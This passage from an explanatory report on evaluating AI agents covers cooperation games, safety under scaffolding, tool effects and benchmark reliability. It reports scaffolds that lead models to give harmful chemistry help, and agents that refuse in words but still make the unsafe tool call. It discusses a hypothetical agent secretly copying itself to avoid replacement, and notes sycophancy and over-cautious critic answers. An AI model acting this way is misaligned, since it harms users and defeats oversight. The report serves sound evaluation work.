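The studies of people on probation gave little support for rescoring slow factors on a fixed timetable, and reassessing after a major change looked more sensible. That only works if someone notices the change. An operator can retest whenever it edits its own prompt, but it won't know to retest when a developer alters the serving software without telling anyone, so it needs regular scheduled tests to catch those changes.

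The interval between tests has to be short. If Grok's 16 hours of bad behavior had started at a random point in the week, a weekly test would have had about a one in ten chance of falling within them, and a daily test about two in three. A weekly test would have had a slightly better than even chance of falling within GPT-4o's four days. The test would also have needed the right content, such as hostile threads for Grok or poor plans for GPT-4o to criticize.

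Running every safety test daily would be too expensive for most operators, but a small fixed set of questions could be affordable. The operator should first run the set several times within an hour or two on a pinned version, to learn how much the scores vary when the model probably hasn't changed. A later score well outside that range would justify running the full tests, even if the version name is the same.

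## Cooperation games: how much depends on the model and how much on the prompt

An experimenter has to vary both the model and its prompt to separate their effects. xAI published no such experiment on Grok, but researchers have run many on cooperation, using simple games that make it easy to count how often an agent cooperates. If that rate depends on the whole configuration and not just the model, an operator can't measure it once and rely on it after every edit to the prompt, because any edit could change it.

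### Two games and their early results

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the usual version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

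In the iterated version, the same players meet repeatedly, so they can reward and punish each other. The Tit-for-Tat strategy, for example, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Over ten rounds against it, a player who always defects gets 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while one who always cooperates gets 30.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play the Donor Game, which is about helping strangers. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource. The agents were paired, and one agent in each pair could give any amount to the other, which received double. No two agents met twice, so a donor could not expect repayment from the recipient, but it could see how generous the recipient had just been to someone else. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing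 their own. This continued for ten generations.

All the agents in a society ran on the same model. Societies built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer over the generations on average, those built on GPT-4o became slightly poorer, and those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend resources to punish a recipient, the Claude societies did even better. The Gemini societies did much worse because their agents punished in 14% of encounters, compared with 0.06% for Claude agents.

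Two of the five Claude societies never learned to cooperate, which weakens the evidence that cooperation is a property of the model. In those two, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its resources on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the other three. These small initial differences may have decided the outcome, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold. Vallinder and Hughes also did not search widely for other prompts, and different prompts might have changed how the models ranked.

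Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) varied the prompt in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, then turned the strategies into programs and played them against each other. ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated with each other in every round and its neutral ones in 99% of rounds, but its aggressive ones did so in only 30%. ChatGPT-4o therefore wrote strategies that cooperated with each other unless the prompt asked for aggressive ones.

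Which prompt produced the better strategies also depended on whether the game included errors. Some prompts described the game directly, while others first presented it as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. When players' moves always went through as intended, Claude's cooperative strategies earned 2.99 points a round against each other with the direct prompt and 2.64 with the realistic one. When each move had a 10% chance of being flipped by accident, they earned 2.07 with the direct prompt and 2.51 with the realistic one. An operator who chose the prompt by testing it in the error-free game would have chosen the one that scored lower when moves could be flipped.

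### A main effect and an interaction

A newer experiment shows how model and prompt combine. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies for three group games. In the Public Goods Game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it, and the game doubles the contributions and splits them equally among all players. In a group of four, a contributor gets back only half of their own unit, but the group does best if everyone contributes.

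Each model wrote 512 strategies with a collective attitude and 512 with a selfish one. To avoid depending on a single word, the researchers used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial". They then ran every strategy against every possible sequence of moves by three opponents over seven rounds. These are the average rates of cooperation for two of the models:

| Model | Collective | Selfish | Difference |
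|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% | 60 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% | 25 points |

A main effect is the average difference one factor makes across the levels of the other. The main effect of the instruction is (60 + 25) / 2 = 42.5 points. Claude averages 38% over both instructions and Gemini averages 26.5%, so the main effect of the model is 11.5 points.

An interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the other. If $y_{mp}$ is the cooperation rate of model $m$ under prompt $p$, it is

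$$(y_{11} - y_{12}) - (y_{21} - y_{22}) = (68 - 8) - (39 - 14) = 35 \text{ points}.$$

Switching from the collective to the selfish instruction lowered Claude's cooperation by 60 points and Gemini's by 25, from 39% to 14%. An operator who had tested Claude under both instructions, but Gemini only under the collective one, might assume the same 60-point drop for Gemini. That would predict a cooperation rate of 39 − 60 = −21%, which is impossible.

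Claude cooperates more than Gemini under the collective instruction and less under the selfish one. Some interactions are artefacts of the scale, since a rate that is already low has little room to fall, but no change of scale can remove a reversal like this one. The main effect of 11.5 points in Claude's favour is therefore misleading for anyone who plans to deploy the models with a selfish prompt.

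### How the variation divides

If risk factors in AI agents work as they do in people, two models given the same prompt should usually differ more than one model given two different prompts. Whether they do depends on which prompts the experimenter compares.

The first three rows of the table below split up the variation among the average rates that Willis and colleagues reported for their three models. In the Collective Risk game, enough players have to contribute to avert a disaster, and in the Common Pool game, players harvest a shared stock that regrows. The last row comes from *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which varied much subtler features of the prompt.

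| Game | What varied in the prompt | Model | Prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | Collective or selfish attitude | 4% | 86% | 10% |
| Collective Risk | Collective or selfish attitude | 3% | 96% | 2% |
| Common Pool | Collective or selfish attitude | 19% | 68% | 13% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Language and size of payoffs | 45% | 11% | 35% |

There is accordingly no fixed share of cooperation that is "due to the model". Telling an agent to be selfish is meant to change its behaviour, so it is no surprise that the instruction dominates the first three rows. Nobody would expect a translation or a change of units to matter as much, and averaged over models it doesn't. But more than a third of the variation in the last row comes from models reacting differently to those changes. (The remaining 9% mixes a three-way interaction with chance.)

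Han and colleagues had five commercial models play 10,000 ten-round games against copies of themselves. The prompt described a criminal interrogation in which players try to keep their penalties low. Each player got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 0 and the other got 10. The researchers then multiplied all four penalties by a constant between 0.01 and 1,000. In theory this leaves the game unchanged, like converting a price from dollars to cents.

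Grok 4.20 had the lowest cooperation rate of the five models at the smallest scale (27%) and the highest when the penalties were twice their original size (91%). Individual models' rates varied by 25 points on average across the scales, but the average of all five varied by only 15 because the models moved in different directions.

The effect of the prompt's language was also inconsistent across models. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reported that cooperation in a Public Goods Game collapsed faster when the prompts were in Vietnamese. In Han and colleagues' games, Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated least in Vietnamese, about 24% of the time, but Grok cooperated most in Vietnamese, about 84% of the time. Comparisons with the Arabic and Chinese prompts are less reliable because those prompts instructed the players to maximise a reward, although the numbers were penalties.

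### When "cooperative" means the opposite

Each player in these games also had a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The variance shares above are averages over the two personas, so they leave out the strangest result. The table shows the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
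|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +58 | +68 |

Across all scales, Qwen3 cooperated 7% of the time when told it was cooperative and 80% of the time when told it was selfish. Han and colleagues think the most likely reason is the story, in which a suspect under interrogation can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the police. Qwen3 and Grok may have taken "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police. This would not explain why Claude and Gemini 3.5 switch direction when the numbers are small, and nobody has another explanation.

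The first wording of the experiment in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) had a similar ambiguity. The experiment told models how similar they were to the other player, but the researchers dropped that wording because the models did not agree on what "similar" referred to. Some interactions may therefore be failures of communication, which a clearer prompt could reduce. *Exploit or conform?* (2026) reports that norm utility prompting made behaviour more consistent between models and within each one.

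The two Gemini rows matter most to an operator. If an operator wrote "You are cooperative" for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and then moved to 3.5 Flash-Lite with the same prompt, the line could have gone from encouraging cooperation to discouraging it, at least in this game with small numbers. Han and colleagues left the 3.1 model out of their main results because Google had served it under a preview name, so nobody can be sure of testing the same model again.

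### Evidence for a stable disposition

Other results make cooperation look more like a lasting trait of the model. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), several models cooperated more than people do, even when the framing changed or the prompt discouraged game-theoretic reasoning.

The largest study, *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), tested 41 open-weight models in six games. It measured how far each group ended up from the best joint outcome, on a scale where 0 is that outcome and 1 is what purely self-interested players would reach. Neither using a different prompt template nor asking the models to reason step by step had a detectable effect. Asking them to think about what the other players were thinking moved the result by 0.035, while changing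 the game moved it by up to 0.52.

The effects of step-by-step reasoning and of thinking about other players are averages over all 41 models, so the apparent contradiction with Han and colleagues' findings may not be real. If a prompt makes half the models more cooperative and half less, its average effect can be zero. Kumar and colleagues' statistical model could not have revealed such a pattern, because it has a separate baseline for each language model but only one effect for each prompting strategy.

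Some evidence suggests that averages do hide large effects of step-by-step reasoning. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had models play repeated games with and without it. In one game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its decision and 7% when it reasoned first. This difference is an extreme case, since the researchers reported the game that most challenged each model, but it came from a single change to the prompt.

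A high score in one cooperation game is weak evidence of how much cooperation to expect in another. Kumar and colleagues found that models came close to the best joint outcome in 64% of runs of a game that requires everyone to match the effort of the least hard-working player, but in only 0.5% of runs of a resource-sharing game.

### Cooperation depends on the other players too

An agent's results can also change with group size, even when the agent stays the same. In the Common Pool game, groups of four Gemini strategies did well with any mixture of collective and selfish players. In groups of 64, even an entirely collective population reached only about half of the possible improvement over the worst outcome.

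Willis and colleagues also simulated users who copy the model and attitude of users whose agents earn more. When agents played the Public Goods Game in groups of four, 40% of the population ended up with collective agents, and welfare was 65% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. With groups of 64, the collective share fell to 11% and welfare to 4%. These results show that a test with a handful of agents is poor evidence about a deployment with many, although the figures are not forecasts, because the simulated users saw each other's earnings and had no loyalty to a product.

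Models also differ in how they respond to their social setting. According to *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents built on Qwen3 and Phi4 needed both repeated meetings and competition between groups to keep cooperating. Agents built on Cogito cooperated more overall, especially when groups competed but agents did not meet repeatedly, possibly because Cogito understood the game less well.

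### Training a model to cooperate

If fine-tuning on one game makes a model cooperate in others, its weights must encode something more general than moves for that game. Liu and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B, a small open model. They collected reasoning examples from a Public Goods Game, kept those that focused on long-term benefits, and trained an adapter on them. They then tested the model in three other games without further training. The table gives cooperation rates when players could see the previous 80 rounds.

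| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Public Goods (used in training) | 50% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Trust Game | 35% | 100% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 17% | 96% |

The model cannot simply have memorised a move, because the games use different names for their options. In the Traveler's Dilemma, where players do best together if both make a high claim, the cooperative choice had a different label from the one in the training data. The researchers selected examples by their style of reasoning, not by the decision, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model learned to think ahead or learned that such reasoning ends in cooperation.

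As with insecure code, narrow training had broad effects, but this time most people would welcome them. However, at some lengths of visible history, between 12% and 25% of runs of the Traveler's Dilemma still collapsed into defection, so one good run would be little evidence that an operator could rely on the model to cooperate. The players were also all copies of the same model. A model that always cooperates with its own copies might also keep cooperating with an opponent that exploits it, which is a fault in an agent that negotiates for someone.

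### Answers and conduct

Most of these games give a model a short description and a few options to choose from, which makes them similar to the questionnaires that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise. They argue that inferring an agent's safety from such answers assumes both that the answers still hold once the model is inside a scaffold and that its behaviour in some situations carries over to others. They concentrate on the first assumption.

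One of their examples is a model that works inside an AI company. In a questionnaire, the model reads in a few sentences that a retrained version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then it has to say whether it would. An agent in that position would receive a stream of chat messages, emails and files. It would learn about the replacement from one cheerful email, among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and it would not be told that it could copy itself or that the choice was a moral one.

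They draw four differences from such cases. An agent's inputs are longer and messier, and its possible actions far more varied. It acts over many steps and reacts to the results. It also processes information differently, since the scaffold may prompt it to plan or remind it of earlier events. They cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but often carried out the same requests when acting as agents. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. They concede that this evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open.

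*Exploit or conform?* found that models' words and actions differed even within a game. Under an ordinary prompt, models' stated beliefs moved towards those of the community's majority, while their actions moved away from it.

The best reply is that a test can predict behaviour without resembling it. Psychologists accept a questionnaire about extraversion if people who score high on it also behave in a more extraverted way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young use the same standard, so the dispute is about whether test scores correlate with behaviour.

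Kumar and colleagues found a link between how models played cooperation games and how well they performed in teams. Each team of agents shared a budget while analysing data and writing a scientific report. Models that had put more effort into a coordination game wrote more accurate reports, and models that had taken more from a shared pool in another game did worse. The association remained when the researchers controlled for other factors, including general ability. The games typically ran 67 times faster than the team tasks.

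This reply justifies using games to compare models, which is a question of risk status. It does not show that a game score gives the right level of risk for any one agent. STABLE-2007, similarly, could rank men moderately well while overstating how many would reoffend. The reply also does not show that a deployed agent becomes more cooperative when an operator rewrites its prompt and its game score rises. That is a question of risk state, and answering it would require running both the games and the team tasks under several prompts for each model.

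In the meantime, an operator can reasonably use games to decide which models to try first. Before relying on the chosen model to cooperate, the operator should test it with the actual system prompt, in its users' languages and with amounts of the size the agent will handle. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) adds an easy check, which is to write the same persona as prose, as a list and as a table and see whether the agent behaves differently.

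## Scaffolds and tools: the same model tested in different software

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubted that a model's answers to test questions still hold once the model is inside a scaffold. An experimenter can check this by giving one model the same questions with and without the scaffold. The weights stay fixed, so any difference beyond chance comes from the software. Gringras (2026) ran this comparison in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scoring 60,112 answers from six leading models as they stood in February 2026.

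### One model, four ways of running it

Each model answered up to 2,617 questions in four ways. In the direct condition, a program sent the question to the model and took its reply. The other three conditions used scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools (a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question).
- The critic scaffold has a second copy of the model look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The first copy may then revise its answer once.
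- Map-reduce splits the question into sub-questions and sends each to a separate copy of the model, called a worker. A final call combines the workers' answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks, or standard test sets. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Gringras combined XSTest and OR-Bench into a third benchmark, which tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. In the fourth, a sycophancy test, a user states their opinions and the model has to avoid simply agreeing. The table shows how each scaffold changed the rate of safe answers, in percentage points.

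| Test | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (BBQ) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Refusal (XSTest and OR-Bench) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All four pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Pooled over the tests, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 68.6% under map-reduce. That is about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

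The critic appears to do little harm in the last row only because gains elsewhere offset a loss on bias. Much of that loss came from excessive caution. On BBQ passages that contain the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% under the critic. Answering "cannot be determined" on these passages is an error, but it isn't bias in the usual sense.

ReAct's small pooled effect is weak evidence about agents with real tools, because its three tools could not reach anything outside the program and the models used any of them in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs.

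### How half a percent can hide 47 points

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in the answers each factor explains. Each safe answer scores 1 and each unsafe one scores 0. The total variance is the average squared distance of these scores from their mean. A factor's share is the variance between the average scores at its levels, divided by the total variance.

The pooled rates give a good approximation for scaffolds. They are 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%, with a mean of 73.65%. When a fraction $p$ of answers is safe, the total variance is $p(1-p)$, so in squared percentage points

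$$\frac{\tfrac14\left(2.25^2+1.45^2+1.35^2+5.05^2\right)}{73.65\times 26.35}\approx\frac{8.6}{1941}\approx 0.4\%.$$

Gringras's fuller calculation gives 0.5%. These are the shares for all the factors, which don't quite add up to 100% because one model has no results for sycophancy:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model and benchmark in combination | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
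| Scaffold and benchmark in combination | 1.5% |
| Model and scaffold in combination | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Everything else, including differences between questions | 77.6% |

Scaffolds can matter even though their share is only 0.5%. Most people would agree that an operator's choice of model matters, yet the model's share is only 1.5%. Both shares are small because single answers vary so much from question to question. If one of the three scaffolds had cut the rate of safe answers from 75% to 55% and the other two had changed nothing, the scaffold's share would still have been under 4%. The benchmark's share is large mostly because some tests are much harder than others. In the direct condition, 91% of answers to the bias questions were safe, against 34% for sycophancy.

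Averaging also cancels effects that go in opposite directions. Map-reduce barely changed the pooled sycophancy score, yet it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. DeepSeek V3.2's truthfulness scores under the critic and under map-reduce differed by 47.5 points, the largest difference for any model on one test.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern in banking, where it tested four models on conduct rules in five scaffolds. The models' average compliance varied little between scaffolds, from 87.3% to 92.1%. But one model, qwen3.8-flash-next, was the most compliant of the four when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). Another showed no detectable effect of the scaffold. With 156 cases per combination of model and scaffold, the evidence that scaffolds affected the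 models differently was only suggestive (p = 0.07). Gringras's much larger sample leaves little doubt that such differences exist.

As in the cooperation games, the effect of changing one part depends on the others. An operator has to check its own model's results on the test it cares about, because it can't predict them from the pooled change or the variance share.

### The missing answer options

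Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce tended to drop the answer options. In a sample of runs that Gringras traced, the options appeared in 75 of the 150 prompts that asked the model to split up a question, but in only 8 of the 423 prompts that the workers received. The workers therefore answered a different question from the one in the test. In the final call, the model received the original question with its options and had to pick one using the workers' answers.

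In the third step of the causal test, Gringras put the options back into the workers' prompts for 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. Opus had given 189 safe answers in the direct condition and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering 29 of the 32 it had lost, or 91%. DeepSeek recovered 66% of its loss, Mistral Large 2 63% and GPT-5.2 40%. Llama 4 recovered nothing. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so that instruction may account for some of the recovery.

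Losing the options explains much, but not all, of the drop in scores in four of the five models. Longer reasoning alone did not reproduce the drop. When Gringras asked models to think step by step with the question intact, scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

The 7.3-point drop may reflect a fault in the test rather than a drop in the models' underlying safety, since real users seldom offer an AI agent four lettered answers. However, users do attach conditions to their requests, such as a list of permitted suppliers or a medicine to avoid, and a scaffold that drops answer options could drop those too.

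Results also depend on how a scaffold is written. In a small test of 50 bias questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce program lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a map-reduce chain built with the LangChain toolkit, which shows the workers the original question, lowered it by 4. An operator therefore can't rely on a published result for "map-reduce" without checking what its own version passes to the workers.

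The restored-options experiment did not cover sycophancy. Gringras suggests another explanation for that result. When a model splits up a question, it sometimes copies the user's political leaning, values or opinions into the sub-questions. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user. The last two columns divide the map-reduce answers by whether the sub-questions mentioned those views.

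| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Sub-questions that mentioned the views | Resisted when they did | Resisted when they did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | 50% | 18.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | 27% | 42.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | 58% | 27.2% | 34.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | 30% | 29.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | 26% | 12.4% | 35.8% |

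This explanation fits the opposite changes in Opus and Llama 4 fairly well. Opus passed on the user's views half the time, and when it did, its answers were much more sycophantic than in the direct condition. Llama 4 usually left the views out, so its workers had no opinion to agree with. But DeepSeek passed them on most often and got only slightly worse. The analysis is also exploratory, and it compares different questions, because each model's own wording decided which column an answer went into. Rerunning the test with the views removed from the sub-questions would show whether the explanation is right.

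The instructions inside a scaffold can matter more than its structure. In a further experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only how forcefully the prompts told the model to review its answer. The mildest version changed bias scores by less than 4 points in every model. The most forceful version, which told the model to look for bias, lowered them by 2 points for Opus and 22 points for Mistral. A forceful instruction to look for misconceptions raised truthfulness scores in all six models, with the largest gain, 19 points, for Llama 4. Editing even one line of a critic's instructions is therefore a change worth testing, even if the surrounding code stays the same.

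A new scaffold can also cause the program that marks the answers to make mistakes. An earlier version of the study identified refusals by keywords. Rescoring with another model as the judge overturned or substantially weakened three of five exploratory findings and refined a fourth. In another case, a bug in the code that read the answers produced a false gap of 48 points. After a change of scaffold, someone should read a sample of the raw answers before accepting a large difference as real.

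### Harmful chemistry requests in five science agents

Gringras tested simple scaffolds on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put four GPT models into five scaffolds that researchers had built for chemistry and biology. They made 50 plainly harmful requests, each asking how to modify a chemical to make it more dangerous. They tried each request three times and counted it as a failure if the agent gave harmful help at least once. The table gives the percentage of requests that failed.

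| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare model) | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

Each request accounts for two percentage points, so the small differences mean little, but the rises for GPT-5.2 to 20%, 24% and 72% are too large to dismiss for that reason. These figures count a failure in any of three attempts, which makes them higher than single-attempt rates. In a single attempt, DrugAgent with GPT-5.2 gave harmful help 50% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% for the bare model.

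GPT-6-Luna's rate was no higher in any agent than as a bare model. That is encouraging, but the model may not have kept refusing. By a keyword count, the bare model explicitly refused 46% of the requests and DrugAgent only 9%. Many of the remaining answers may have been incomplete or technically wrong, and a more capable model could correct them. Under adversarial prompting, scaffolds often made the models, including GPT-6-Luna, much more likely to comply.

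An operator could not have predicted the dangerous combinations from how well the agents worked. On 50 difficult science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62% by itself. STELLA raised this to 76% without increasing harmful compliance, while ChemToolAgent raised it to 68% and increased harmful compliance tenfold. DrugAgent lowered the score to 28% and had the highest harmful compliance. A language model judged which answers were harmful, so experts would still need to check how much real help those answers gave.

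These results also count against the idea that slow layers set an agent's baseline and fast layers move it around that baseline. The four bare models differ by at most 8 points, while DrugAgent raises GPT-5.2's harmful compliance by 70. If an operator running DrugAgent on GPT-6-Luna switched to GPT-5.2 during an outage, they would expect almost no change based on tests of the bare models, but harmful compliance would rise from 4% to 72%. Gringras's pooled scores fit the idea better, since the models ranged from 67% to 90% in the direct condition and the scaffolds' averages differed by only about 7 points.

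Stronger models may not be better protected against attacks. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that write software, found that the choice of scaffold affected stronger models more than weaker ones. It also found that two models that each completed 97.2% of ordinary tasks differed by 39 percentage points in how often attacks on them succeeded.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson can't say which part of a scaffold was responsible, because each scaffold has its own instructions, extra context, tools, repeated calls and control logic, and the experiment added them all at once. The researchers also switched off the tools in Biomni and either the external tools or the memory in STELLA, again with adversarial prompts. Compliance changed only a little, and in no consistent direction. This suggests that the tools were not the main cause in those two agents, although STELLA kept its code interpreter,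 which it needed to produce an answer. Until someone tests the parts separately, it is reasonable to follow the researchers' advice to test the whole agent, keep the bare model as a comparison, and test again when the model, instructions, tools or control logic change.

### The two effects of a tool

A tool can make an agent more dangerous, just as access to a weapon makes a person more dangerous. The person's intentions may be the same, but an attack is more likely to succeed and do serious harm. Similarly, a model that agrees to write a threatening message can send it only if it has a tool such as an email account. Risk assessors already score something similar in people, since ACUTE-2007 includes an item on access to victims.

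A tool also changes what the model reads. The scaffold has to describe each tool in the model's context, and it later adds the tool's output. This can change how likely the model is to attempt something harmful in the first place. If we write the expected harm from a request as

$$P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt})\times \text{severity},$$

then access to a tool mainly raises the last two terms, while its description and output act on the first.

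Several studies from autumn 2026 provide evidence for the effect on the first term. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change in how models refuse appears as soon as they can see a tool, before anyone tells them to use it. The models still held a lot of information about whether a request was harmful, but that information led to refusal less reliably. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding tools increased policy violations with identical prompts.

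*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested models on 2,304 prompts and found that they sometimes declined an unsafe request in words but made the tool call anyway. In the worst case, this kind of gap between words and actions affected 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. But restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five, so a weaker signal can't be the only cause.

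Tool output seems to have its own effect on refusals. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text refused harmful requests less often when they used tools. One reason was that the original request became less prominent as tool output piled up after it. Repeating the request and the image just before the final answer partly fixed the problem.

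A tester can separate the effect of a tool's description from the effect of a working tool by testing three versions of an agent. The first has no tool, the second sees the tool's description but gets an error whenever it calls the tool, and the third has the working tool. A difference in attempted misuse between the first two versions comes from the description. The third version shows what the agent can accomplish with the tool and what it does after reading real output. This version should run in a closed test environment where a successful call can't hurt anyone.

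An operator can often work out what a new tool makes possible by reading its permissions. A calendar tool that can only read appointments can't delete files, for example. But its description might still make the agent less likely to refuse requests that have nothing to do with calendars, and the operator can't rule that out from the permissions. Because the model reads the description, even a harmless-looking edit to it is a change to the prompt. Removing a tool is also a change, and it could make an agent either better or worse.

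### A score for the model or for the whole agent

If scores depend so much on the scaffold, it is doubtful whether a model has a general level of safety that one number could express. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people, gives a way to ask this. It treats the scaffolds and benchmarks in a study as samples from a wider range that the tester could have used. The coefficient $G$ is

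$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ is the variance of the differences between models that would persist whatever scaffolds and benchmarks the tester chose, and the error term is the variance of the differences that would change with that choice. $G$ ranges from 0, where the scores contain no information about lasting differences, to 1, where another choice would rank the models in the same way.

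Gringras estimated $G$ at 0.251 for the combined safety score. By that estimate, the lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 4.5 for the error. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only five models, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879. Dropping only the sycophancy test would raise the estimate to 0.58. The data therefore give a developer no good reason to base a release decision on a combined score, though they don't prove that such a score is useless.

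In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied the same theory to tests of what agents can do. They used nearly 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, in areas such as programming, web browsing and customer service. For each benchmark, they estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree between two scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one where agents reproduce scientific results. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for the lowest estimate runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

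More tasks would not help much. With $n_a$ scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}+\sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{scaffold}}/n_a}.$$

If the two variances are equal, reliability can't exceed 0.5 with one scaffold, however many tasks the tester runs, but four scaffolds raise the limit to 0.8. In Hardy and colleagues' data, even infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.1 on any benchmark.

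The reliability of ranking models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across the nine benchmarks. When the researchers ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold instead, it ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. These results suggest that an operator can learn more reliably about the agent it will deploy by testing that agent directly than by relying on a result from another agent that runs on the same model. The benchmarks measure ability, so the figures may differ for safety.

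A scaffold can also hide almost all the differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable source and removes the duplicates. The original scaffold handled errors, duplicates and submission itself, and seven models, from Claude Fable 5 to Llama 3.3 70B, submitted identical files. When the models had to do this work themselves, four still got perfect scores and two scored zero. An operator that had tested only the first version would have seen no difference between the models, but the differences would matter a great deal if it later simplified the scaffold.

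### Rerunning an agent that has not changed

Before blaming a new scaffold for a lower score, a tester needs to know how much the score varies when nothing has changed, and can find out by running the unchanged agent again.

Zhang and colleagues did one such rerun on τ-bench, which tests how agents handle customer-service requests. With the same scaffold and settings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded at 11 of 15 tasks (0.733) in the first run and 13 (0.867) in the second. The researchers had also run three models in all four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-4o's score the most, from 10 successes to 6, a difference of 0.267. Repeating the test unchanged moved Sonnet's score by 0.133, two thirds of the largest difference between its scaffolds (0.200). None of the differences between scaffolds was statistically significant.

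A rough calculation shows how many tasks would be enough. Two of Sonnet's 15 results flipped, or about 13%. If flips are independent and equally likely in either direction, the difference between two runs of $n$ tasks has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.13}{n}}.$$

That is 9 percentage points for 15 tasks and 2 points for about 330. The flip rate comes from a single rerun, so operators should measure their own flip rate.

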